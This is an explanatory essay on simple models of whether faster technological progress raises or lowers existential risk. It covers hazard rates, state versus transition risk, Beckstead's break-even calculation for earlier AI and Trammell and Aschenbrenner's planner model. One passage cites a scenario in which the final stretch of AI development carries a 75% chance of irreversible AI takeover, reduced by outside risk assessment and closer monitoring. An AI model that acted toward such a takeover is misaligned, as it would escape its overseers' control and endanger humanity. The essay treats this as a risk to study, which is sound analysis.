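# Simple models of how the speed of technological progress affects existential risk

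## Existential risk as a rate, and what it means to speed up technology

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that wipes out humanity or ruins human welfare just as completely and permanently. Some technologies add to this risk, and the usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Others, such as vaccines, reduce it, and a society that has grown rich through technology can also afford more protection. In a small literature, economists and philosophers study how these effects balance, mostly using models of a few equations. They ask whether faster technological progress would raise or lower the chance that humanity ever destroys itself.

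In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) trace the suspicion that growth endangers survival back to at least the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. They see it again in the 2023 call for a pause in AI development by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. They dispute this suspicion, and much of the dispute depends on whether we are asking if an existential catastrophe will ever happen or if one will happen soon. A policy can make the next decade more dangerous and the whole future less so, or the reverse.

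### From a yearly hazard to the chance of survival

The models treat danger as a rate. The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a world that reaches one New Year has a 999 in 1,000 chance of reaching the next. To survive a century it must pass that test a hundred times, so the chances multiply. Multiplying many numbers just below 1 comes to nearly the same thing as adding up the small risks and taking e to the power of minus the sum, which gives the formula that most of these models share:

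S = exp(−∫δ dt)

The integral is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over time. It can exceed 1, or even be infinite, so it is not a probability. S is the probability of surviving the period. Over all future time, S is called the survival probability, the chance that no human-caused existential catastrophe ever happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural disasters, citing an estimate that the risk of human extinction from such disasters is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century.

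The illustrative figure of 0.1% a year comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Over a century, the cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival, S, is about 0.905, so the risk of catastrophe is about 9.5%. The chance of survival drops to 37% over a thousand years and to about one in 22,000 over ten thousand. If the rate stays constant forever, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is true even at a rate of one in a million a year, although catastrophe would take longer on average.

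If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every hundred years, the first century adds about 0.072 to the cumulative risk, the second 0.036, and the third 0.018. The total over all time is only about 0.144, so the survival probability is about 87%.

A falling hazard still gives no chance of surviving forever if it falls too slowly. Suppose it drops to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. The chance of surviving ten thousand years is then about 63%, and the chance of surviving a million years is about 40%, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. For that probability to be positive, the hazard has to fall faster than in inverse proportion to time.

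### The time of perils

Anyone who thinks the present hazard is high, and still hopes for a very long future, must therefore think the danger is temporary. Such a period is called the time of perils, a limited stretch of high existential risk followed by lasting safety for those who survive it. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and with it the power to destroy themselves. Some limit its use and survive, while others perish. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have examined what living in such a period would mean for people who care about the distant future.

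A calculation by Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much the expected value of the future depends on whether existential risk falls. If every century carries the same risk r, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. That is four centuries at a risk of 20% a century, and 999 at 0.1%. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century forever after, Thorstad's formula for the time of perils gives about 640. Nearly all of that value comes after the dangerous period, so it depends on the claim that the period will end.

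Thorstad considers that claim poorly supported. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that its defenders have mostly just asserted it. They offer an economic reason for it, the existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate rises and then falls as technology and wealth grow.

### Four things called faster progress

People who argue about the pace of progress may mean quite different changes. Suppose the level of technology grows at 2% a year by default.

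The level of technology could rise above its trend for a while and then return to its old path. For example, a crash programme might put technology 22% above trend, equal to ten years' growth, before a slump erases that lead. Technology would then reach all later levels no sooner than it would have otherwise. If the hazard depends on the level of technology, the change in cumulative risk is the hazard at the raised level minus the hazard at the normal level, multiplied by the length of the episode.

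Technology could also make the same 22% jump and keep it, growing at 2% a year from there, so that it reaches every later level ten years early. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord calls a lasting jump of this kind an advancement. He warns against imagining large ones, because moving all of civilisation ahead by a single year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive. He expects even well-placed efforts to gain only days.

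By contrast, a permanently higher growth rate, which Ord calls a speed-up, produces a lead that keeps widening. At 3% growth instead of 2%, the world is five years ahead of the default path after a decade and fifty years ahead after a century. Ord doubts that many speed-ups are possible, because bringing forward a change that would have happened anyway is only an advancement. His example of such a change is agriculture, which arose independently in at least five places.

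In these models, acceleration means that technology moves faster through a given range of levels, whether that range is short or endless. Both the lasting jump and the higher growth rate count as acceleration. The brief rise does not, because the time gained on the way up is later lost. Stagnation is the opposite extreme, in which technology stays at its present level permanently.

The fourth change is to speed up one technology alone. Differential technological development means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well cut pandemic risk by more than any change in the general pace of research. But their results concern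 a balanced acceleration of all technologies, so a reader can't use them to decide whether to fund faster work in one field.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that the case for speeding up progress can easily fail on grounds other than survival, even when the acceleration is balanced. Suppose that life keeps improving and that humanity will end one day. If the end has a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which may be far higher. If progress itself causes the end, through an invention that inevitably leads to extinction, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity has the same history minus one year at today's quality. If v₀ is the value of a year now, v₁ is the value of the last year and t is the number of years by which progress is advanced,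 Ord approximates the change in total value as (v₁ − v₀)t in the first case and −v₀t in the second.

Both cases assume that the end comes at a definite time. In the hazard-rate models, it may not come at all. Ord notes that his second result could become positive again if an advancement also avoided the risk of the years it skipped. Whether an advancement avoids that risk depends on where the risk comes from.

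### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a distinction between two kinds of risk. State risk persists for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from introducing a new technology and passes once the technology is established. *State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum topic entry, gives an asteroid strike as an example of state risk, because with no means of deflection, the chance of being hit by 2030 is greater than the chance of being hit by 2029. It gives AI as the clearest candidate for transition risk.

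Speed affects state risks and transition risks differently. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4.9% if the world spends fifty years in the dangerous state, and to about 2.5% if it gets through in twenty-five. A transition with a 5% chance of disaster has that chance whether it happens in ten years or in fifty, unless something else changes in the meantime, such as how well people have prepared. This gives a reason to hurry through a state risk, but no default reason to hurry or delay a transition.

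*Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that he judges the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low relative to the transition risk of building it. This is a large part of why he regards fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable. Someone who thought waiting was more dangerous, or the transition less dangerous, could accept the distinction between state and transition risk and still want faster progress.

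### What the economists add

In the models so far, the hazard rate depends only on technology, and nobody acts to reduce it. Economists add people who respond to the risk, using standard tools from growth theory.

In these models, the technology level is a single number, A, usually the amount people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. In the simplest models, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. At 2% a year, A doubles about every 35 years.

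A utility function then converts consumption into welfare. The usual one is u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose units in which a consumption level of 1 gives a life neither better nor worse than death, so welfare at that level is zero. The curvature of utility, γ, determines how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to half its previous value if γ is 1, and to about 35% if γ is 1.5.

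More importantly, utility has an upper limit once γ exceeds 1. At γ = 1.5, raising consumption from 1 to 4 adds one unit of welfare, going from 4 to 16 adds half a unit, and going from 16 to 64 adds a quarter, so the total gain never reaches 2. At γ = 1, each quadrupling adds the same 1.39 units, however high consumption already is. A rich society therefore has little to gain from more consumption and nearly everything to lose in a catastrophe if γ is 1.5, but it always has something substantial to gain if γ is 1.

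The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker gives less weight to later welfare. At 2% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much as welfare today, and welfare two centuries from now for about 2%. Economists discount money at a higher rate than welfare because they expect future people to be richer and so to benefit less from each extra dollar. Ord rejects discounting welfare merely because it comes later, and reports that most moral philosophers do too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow almost any discount rate on welfare, because they want their analysis to include decision-makers who care little about the distant future.

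Those in charge appear in the models as a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who sets safety policy for the whole society. At each moment the planner decides how much possible consumption to give up in order to lower the hazard rate. The sacrifice might be a ban on a risky production process or the cost of a system for detecting pandemics. The aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

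∫ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(C(t)) dt

The planner adds up the welfare of every future moment, weighting each by how soon it comes and by the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it. The discount rate affects only the planner's choices. To judge whether acceleration was good for survival, the modellers use the undiscounted cumulative risk, in which a catastrophe in a thousand years counts as much as one tomorrow. A short-sighted planner's choices can therefore either raise or lower the chance of long-run survival.

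### What such a model is for

Ord hopes to learn from his diagrams of humanity's future how the value of an action scales, such as whether it grows with the length of the future or only with the height that civilisation finally reaches. He compares the diagrams to the supply and demand curves in an economics textbook, which teach something about a tax even though they aren't drawn to scale. Models this small aren't meant to predict the date or probability of extinction.

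Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress raises or lowers existential risk, and under what conditions. Their simulation yields a survival probability, but they chose some of its settings partly to make the curve easy to read, so the number is an illustration, not a forecast. Their main claim is that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster progress. This is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and the claim weakens to "ambiguous" where the danger lies in developing a technology. It also depends on policy being optimal, or at least not failing badly for long. They claim only that their treatment of transition risk offers "two limited lessons". They add that if someone finds a plausible model with the opposite result, choosing between the two will require evidence.

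## The view that the balance is unknown: a break-even calculation for earlier AI

The simplest model in this literature comes from Beckstead's *Differential Technological Development* (2015). It covers only advanced AI and has no planner, utility function or discount rate. Beckstead used it to assess whether developing advanced AI sooner would raise or lower the risk of human extinction this century, and he concluded that the net effect is unclear. He wrote the piece for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grGrant-making organisation that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff wanted to know which fields of science were promising to speed up and which might become more dangerous if accelerated.

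Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for the dangers of AI. But AI that arrives safely could help prevent other catastrophes, and the sooner it arrives, the fewer years the world is exposed to them. Beckstead treats AI as a transition risk and everything else as state risk. He quantifies only the benefit of less exposure, then calculates how much AI risk would have to rise to cancel it.

### The inputs and the break-even point

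The probabilities come from an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports median estimates of 19% for human extinction before 2100 and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Beckstead takes the remaining 14 percentage points as the risk from everything else. He spreads them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, ignores everything after 2100, and assumes that safe AI, once it exists, makes the other risks negligible.

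Fourteen points over 85 years is about 0.165 points a year, so if AI comes a year early and goes well, the world avoids about 0.165 points of other risk. To cancel that benefit, AI risk would have to rise by the same 0.165 points, which is 3.29% of its original 5%. If losing a year of preparation raises AI risk by less than this, the earlier date is safer. A five-year speed-up removes 0.82 points of other risk and breaks even at a 16.47% rise in AI risk, and a ten-year speed-up breaks even at 32.94%. In general:

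break-even rise in AI risk = (years gained ÷ 85) × (other risk ÷ AI risk)

The date of AI's arrival does not appear in this formula. Because Beckstead spreads the other risks evenly, a year gained in the 2030s is worth as much as a year gained in the 2080s. The absolute size of the risks drops out too. He guesses that the survey attracted people unusually worried about catastrophe, but if they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the break-even point would still be 3.29%. It moves only if they misjudged AI relative to the other dangers. His second table therefore varies the ratio of AI risk to all other risk, and gives the rise in AI risk that would cancel the benefit of each speed-up:

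| Speed-up | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.76% | 3.92% | 1.18% | 0.39% | 0.12% |
| 5 years | 58.82% | 19.61% | 5.88% | 1.96% | 0.59% |
| 10 years | 117.65% | 39.22% | 11.76% | 3.92% | 1.18% |

The survey's ratio of 5 to 14 is about 0.36. Someone who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous as everything else combined should accept a ten-year speed-up even if it doubles AI risk, but someone who thinks it is ten times as dangerous should refuse a one-year speed-up that raises AI risk by even one part in 800. When GiveWell (2015) first published the post on its blog, a reader, Brian Tomasik, replied that his ratio was close to 10, so under the model he still should not speed up AI.

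### What a year of preparation is worth

To use the table, a reader needs to know how much AI risk rises when the world loses a year of preparation. Beckstead gives no estimate, largely because he "couldn't think of any simple and reasonable way to model that". The first years of safety research might achieve the most, or later years might build on earlier ones and achieve more. Research might also work better once AI is more advanced and people can see what they are dealing with. If advanced AI is very distant, losing a few years might make little difference to how well prepared the world is. A survey about the probability of disasters contains no evidence for choosing among these possibilities.

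Beckstead instead gives an example in which 20 more years of research would halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. If the risk falls linearly, each year of research removes 0.125 percentage points, so each year of speed-up adds 0.125 points of AI risk. It also removes 0.165 points of other risk, so total risk falls by 0.04 points for each year of speed-up. Beckstead claims this only for the average year, and warns that the analysis becomes much more complicated if the probabilities don't divide evenly across years.

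He does not work through that complication. The calculations from here to the end of the next table use his numbers but are not his. Suppose research reduces AI risk by the same percentage each year, instead of by the same number of percentage points. To halve the risk in 20 years, it must remove about 3.4% of the remaining risk each year. If AI arrives one year early, the risk is 5% × 2^(1/20), or 5.176%. Losing that first year of research therefore adds about 0.176 points of risk, which is more than the 0.165 points gained, so arriving a year early is worse on balance.

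| AI arrives earlier by | Fall in other risk | Rise in AI risk, straight line | Rise in AI risk, steady percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.165 points | 0.125 points | 0.176 points |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 0.63 points | 0.95 points |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 1.25 points | 2.07 points |

On both assumptions, 20 extra years of research reduce AI risk to 2.5%. Under the steady-percentage assumption, more of that reduction comes in the early years, so a short delay is worthwhile but a long one is not. After about eighteen months of delay, further research would reduce AI risk more slowly than the other risks accumulate. A 20-year delay would increase total risk on either assumption, because it would add 3.29 percentage points of other risk while removing 2.5 points of AI risk.

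On the same numbers, a one-year speed-up breaks even if research would halve AI risk in about 15 years, assuming the risk falls in a straight line, or about 21 years, assuming it falls by a steady percentage. The speed-up reduces total risk only if halving would take longer than that. Between 15 and 21 years, the answer depends on the shape of the curve, and Beckstead's example of 20 years falls in this range. Saying whether a speed-up would help or harm would therefore take remarkable confidence about the future of a research field.

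One reason to prefer the steady percentage is that a straight line starting at 5% and falling by 0.125 points a year reaches zero after 40 years and can't continue. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) also uses a steady percentage. In its model, waiting is better as long as the yearly percentage gain in the chance of safe deployment is larger than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk of deploying a superintelligent system falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, this rule implies waiting until the deployment risk is down to about 1%. But a steady percentage is still an assumption. If safety research reduces risk mostly in the last few years before AI arrives, speeding up the early stages would remove only the less useful years and add less risk than either curve implies.

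Others have since tried to estimate the number Beckstead left out. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, agrees with him that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI risk is high relative to the other risks, and to increase it otherwise. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on AI alignment, the problem of giving such systems beneficial goals, would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That is about six times Beckstead's 0.165 points, so on these two figures delay would reduce total risk.

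McAleese grants that the estimate is very uncertain, but argues that it only needs to be right to within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ by much more than that. That is accurate enough for a comparison with natural disasters, whose risk he puts at about 0.0001% a year, but not for a comparison with Beckstead's figure, which would favor faster progress if the true value were a tenth of McAleese's estimate, or 0.1 points a year.

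More recent figures for the benefit of slowing down are larger, though no better established. In an example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the final stretch of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The chance falls to around 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. AI Futures Project stresses that it is highly uncertain about these figures. The regime would also push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring, so the 35-point difference can't be attributed to the extra time alone. Gan (2026) builds a scenario on these numbers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes, which can be positive or negative depending on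 how fast safety knowledge grows. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doesn't work out which date would minimise existential risk, leaving that to future work that he says "might never get done".

### Which limitations could reverse the answer

Beckstead lists eight limitations of his model. One of them, the uncertain returns to preparation, can clearly reverse the sign of the result. He also lacks confidence in the survey's probabilities, and errors in them can reverse the sign too if they change the ratio of AI risk to other risks. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advise taking the survey's results with "a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and expected several biases to have affected the estimates.

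The other limitations can be tested against his straight-line example, in which the balance favors speed by 0.04 points a year. He does not make these calculations, but the survey's medians for particular dangers are enough for a rough check.

The easiest assumption to doubt is that the other risks are spread evenly over the century. Beckstead expects the risks from future technologies to be small now, peak later and perhaps then decline. The effect of speeding up AI would then depend on the order in which technologies arrive. If advanced AI would come in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom, which could produce new weapons) in 2060, AI already comes first, and bringing it forward doesn't reduce the risks from such manufacturing. In the survey, nanotechnology weapons and accidents make up about 5.5 of the 14 points. Without them, getting AI a year earlier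 avoids only 0.1 points of risk and adds 0.125, so total risk rises. If nanotechnology would instead arrive a year or two before AI, a small speed-up could put AI first and avoid much of the 5.5 points at once.

Safe AI may also fail to end the other risks. Beckstead thinks biological weapons might become much less threatening, but nuclear and other advanced weapons could still do enormous damage. The survey's median for extinction through war is 4%. If AI left that risk unchanged, a year gained would be worth about 0.118 points, and speeding up AI would be slightly harmful on balance. In his reply, Tomasik added that narrower AI systems might give small groups more power to destroy things before safe AI arrives.

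Michael Anuzis, another reader of the GiveWell post, thought a different limitation greatly undermined the calculation. The 5% estimate for AI must already reflect some view of when AI will arrive and how well prepared the world will be, but the survey had no question on either. Those views could change the result substantially in either direction. Suppose the participants gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2100. It could then shorten the exposure to other risks this century in only half the cases, which cuts the expected benefit of a year's speed-up to about 0.08 points. The added risk from AI stays at 0.125 points, because the 5% already averages over both cases, so speeding up does more harm than good. Suppose instead that they expected safe AI to arrive around 2060 and end the other dangers. Their 14 points of other risk would then be spread over 45 years instead of 85, so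 gaining a year would be worth 0.31 points, and speeding up would do more good than harm even with the steady percentage.

Beckstead also leaves out several effects of speed besides the length of exposure. The pace of progress might affect which country or company develops advanced AI first, and that developer's attitude to safety. He suggests that developers in the fairly peaceful world of 2015 seemed more likely to put safety first than developers in a less stable one, which would favour an early date. The pace could also change how much computing hardware is available when advanced AI arrives, and hence how powerful the first systems are, as well as the time between AI becoming possible and adequate safeguards being in place. He doesn't quantify these effects, but any of them could easily outweigh 0.04 points a year.

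The model counts only extinction, so it omits lesser disasters and lasting benefits. Including them would not change the effect on extinction risk, but it could change whether a reader favours faster AI. The survey's participants gave AI a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people and a 5% chance of killing everyone. For war, the two figures were 30% and 4%, and for the worst engineered pandemic 10% and 2%. Ending the other risks early is therefore more valuable to someone who wants to prevent disasters on the scale of a billion deaths than to someone concerned only with extinction. Tomasik, however, thinks that people who care much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose faster AI even if it makes extinction less likely, because advanced AI would probably colonise space and might spread suffering there.

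The remaining limitation mostly changes the size of the effect. The same action, such as publishing a series of important papers, might bring AI forward by much more if AI is 20 years away than if it is over a century away. For any one arrival date, this changes the number of years gained, which scales the benefit and the harm together under the straight-line assumption. It can change whether the net effect is good or bad only for someone who is unsure of the date and averages over several. Beckstead guesses that if AI comes late, the world will probably be better prepared for it and will already face other dangerous technologies, and both of these favour speed. An action that brings AI forward most when AI is near would therefore have its largest effect in the cases where hurrying is least attractive.

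## The view that faster technology lowers long-run risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider risk over all future time, whereas Beckstead considered it only up to 2100. They also model faster progress in every technology together rather than in just one, and they reach a more definite answer. They find that if the danger is a state risk and policy responds sensibly to it, faster progress either lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens or leaves it unchanged. They start with a model that contains only the hazard rate and the level of technology. They then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, which gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually.

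### Adding up risk by level of technology

Suppose the world passes through three stages of technology, each lasting fifty years. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 0.3% in the second, 0.05% in the third and negligible after that. The stages add 0.05, 0.15 and 0.025 to the cumulative risk, for a total of 0.225, so the survival probability is about 80%. If technology moves twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative risk halves, and the survival probability rises to 89%.

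Speeding up only the first stage also raises the survival probability, to 82%, because the world skips 25 years of lesser danger and the most dangerous stage lasts as long as before. But that stage begins after 25 years instead of 50, so the chance of a catastrophe within the first 50 years nearly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.5%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do the same sum for a technology level that changes continuously:

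X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

X is the cumulative risk and Ȧ is the speed at which technology rises. The left-hand integral runs over time and the right-hand one over levels of technology. Since 1/Ȧ is the time spent on each unit of progress, each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time the world spends there. An acceleration raises Ȧ over some range of levels, which shrinks the contribution of that range and leaves the contributions of other levels unchanged. This holds whether the hazard is rising or falling across the range. A sudden jump takes no time, so it removes the contribution of the skipped levels.

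If X is finite, any acceleration therefore raises the survival probability. If X is infinite, catastrophe is already certain, so acceleration can't make it more likely. A permanent acceleration might then help, but a temporary one doesn't, because it subtracts a finite amount from an infinite total. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of its starting level, the hazard falls too slowly for X to be finite. If technology instead grows exponentially at 2% a year, X is 0.05 and the survival probability is about 95%.

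In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation raises long-run risk. They assume that the hazard is above zero at every level of technology, so a world that stops at any level accumulates risk without limit. They argue that setbacks are dangerous for a similar reason. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, the hazard might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialisation and biotechnological dangers again. After enough such setbacks, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

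These results concern whether a catastrophe ever happens, not how soon. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, suggests that stagnation might be better if the present hazard is low and the coming peak, perhaps from advanced AI, is very high. Suppose the hazard is now 0.01% a year, and continued progress brings a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety. Under stagnation, the world has a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years, but less than a 10% chance of surviving longer than about 23,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's criterion favours continued progress, while someone who cares mostly about the next thousand years would prefer stagnation.

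The assumption that a stagnant world stays dangerous may also be wrong. Another commenter, in *Existential risk and economic growth*, expects the hazard to drop to near zero if growth stops, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. If so, the danger is mostly transition risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner model separately without reaching a definite answer.

### A planner who can pay for safety

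So far the model includes no reason for the hazard ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if progress has made the world more dangerous, speeding it up to reduce risk would rest on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. The result also requires every influence on the hazard to speed up equally. In one case they construct, safety improves on a fixed schedule, and faster technology turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe.

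They therefore add a planner, who chooses the share x of possible consumption A that people actually consume, between 0 and 1:

C = Ax

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with α > 0, β > α and β > 1

The constant δ̄ sets the overall size of the hazard. The exponents α and β determine how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to the planner's choice.

The condition α > 0 means that technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. With α = 1, the hazard doubles when technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share of what they could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α > 0 because they want to show that survival is possible even if every advance is dangerous in itself.

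If β > α, a society can use its new wealth to become safer without consuming less. Suppose technology doubles and people put the whole gain into protection, keeping their consumption constant. Then x halves, and the hazard is multiplied by 2^(α−β). With α = 1 and β = 2, it halves. If β were no larger than α, putting the whole gain into protection would not reduce the hazard, and people could become safe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilisation.

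The condition β > 1 gives safety spending diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the second tenth removes another 17%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Spending about 0.06% of the world's consumption would therefore reduce the risk by at least 5.4%, which implies a β of more than 86. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to show that β exceeds 1 over some range of spending. Their simulation sets β at 2, which makes safety far more expensive than the estimate suggests.

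### Why the hazard rises and then falls

The planner compares the welfare from a little more consumption with the damage from a little more risk. One more unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so raising consumption by 1% adds welfare equal to 1% of C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by about β%. The expected loss from this is β% of δ times v, where v is the discounted value of everything civilisation can still look forward to. Once the planner is giving anything up for safety, the two sides must balance:

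C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

In a poor society, the left side is larger even when people consume everything they can, because extra consumption is very valuable, the future is not yet worth much, and the hazard is still low. The planner therefore sets x at 1 and spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises at the rate αg, where g is the growth rate of technology. As technology advances, δ and v both rise, and if γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) falls. Eventually the two sides become equal, and from then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

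The balance condition also shows why the hazard falls when γ exceeds 1. Growing consumption reduces the left side, and v can't fall, so δ must fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarise this by calling safety a luxury. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth four years' consumption to someone consuming 9 units, and ten years' to someone consuming 36. Aschenbrenner gives a historical version of the argument in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress), writing that people will now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they would have a hundred years ago, because they are richer.

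The long-run speed of the fall takes two lines of algebra. With γ above 1, utility has an upper limit, so v levels off, and the balance condition then makes the hazard fall at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption. The hazard function gives a second expression for the same change, αg + β(g_C − g), where g_C is the growth rate of consumption. Setting the two equal gives:

growth of consumption = (β − α)g / (β + γ − 1)

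fall in the hazard = (γ − 1)(β − α)g / (β + γ − 1)

With α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year in the long run. The table gives the same calculation for two other values of γ. The last column shows the chance of surviving forever if the hazard starts at 0.18% a year, about the peak in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and then falls at the long-run rate.

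| Curvature γ | Growth of consumption | Fall in the hazard | Time for the hazard to halve | Chance of survival from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95% a year | 0.10% a year | 728 years | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.80% a year | 0.40% a year | 173 years | 64% |
| 2 | 0.67% a year | 0.67% a year | 104 years | 76% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a different γ would also change the height and date of the peak, and because the hazard falls faster at first, while v is still growing. Even so, it shows that a γ above 1 may not be very reassuring. At 1.1, survival is possible, but the hazard falls so slowly that most of the risk is still ahead.

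If γ is 1 or less, civilisation has no chance of surviving forever. When γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, so the balance condition makes the hazard inversely proportional to v, the value of the future. This value grows linearly, so the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, which is just too slow for civilisation to survive indefinitely. With the other settings unchanged, the hazard in year t is eventually about 1/t. It is 0.1% a year after a thousand years and 0.01% after ten thousand, but civilisation has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving from the first date to the second, and the same chance of surviving each later tenfold increase in its age.

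When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and extra consumption remains so attractive that the hazard stops falling and settles at a constant level. At γ = 0.9, with the other settings unchanged, that level is 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy. A world that stagnated at a hazard of 0.01% a year could expect to last ten thousand years, but a growing one would end up with a life expectancy of about a thousand years. The chance of permanent survival is zero in both.

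### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so its 75th year is roughly the present. They take γ = 1.5, 2% growth and a 2% discount rate as central estimates from macroeconomics. They set the present hazard at about 0.1% a year and choose values that make it peak around year 100, so the peak date of about 2049 is an assumption.

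The probability of surviving from now on is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. About 0.035 of that comes before the hazard peaks, and the rest, more than nine-tenths, comes during the long decline. The result therefore depends much more on how quickly the hazard falls than on how high it is today.

The decline requires people to give up much of their potential consumption. After the peak, x falls by at least 1.2% a year, so a century later people are giving up about 70% or more of what they could consume. They are still richer than before, because technology has grown more than sevenfold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Ord that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one part in 700,000 of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the true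 sacrifice, partly because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation, but it is still very far below 70%.

They then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years today. The world skips the risk it would have faced over the next ten years, which is 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011. The survival probability rises by a factor of 1.011, from 65% to about 65.7%. The hazard is still rising at this point, so the jump also raises the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years, from about 1.1% to 1.3%.

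A gain of 0.7 points is small for a jump of that size. A one-year jump would add less than 0.07 points, and a jump of a few days, which is what Ord expects from even well-placed efforts, would add less than a thousandth of a point. A permanently higher growth rate would do much more. If growth rose from 2% to 3% forever, the world would spend a third less time at every later level of technology. Cumulative risk would fall by at least a third, raising the survival probability to at least 75%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't give this figure, but it follows from their result that faster growth never makes the planner less careful at a given level of technology.

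Faster growth can make the planner more careful before it arrives. A richer future is worth more, so v rises as soon as the planner expects it, and a higher v justifies spending more on safety now. In the model without a planner, acceleration reduces risk only by shortening the time spent at each level.

A temporary rise in technology also has a different effect once the planner starts spending on safety. While technology is 22% above trend, the hazard is 22% higher if safety spending has not begun and about 4% lower if it has, because the planner then puts enough of the extra wealth into safety to outweigh the extra danger.

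Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the effect of wealth with that of patience. A lower discount rate also raises v and so makes the planner more careful. They describe the two effects as comparable in scale, but with the simulation's parameter values, the effect of patience is much larger. In the long run, technology 22% above its path lowers the hazard by about 4%, while dividing the discount rate by 1.22 lowers it by about 15%. The effects would be equal at γ = 3, twice the value in the simulation.

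### How slowly technology can grow

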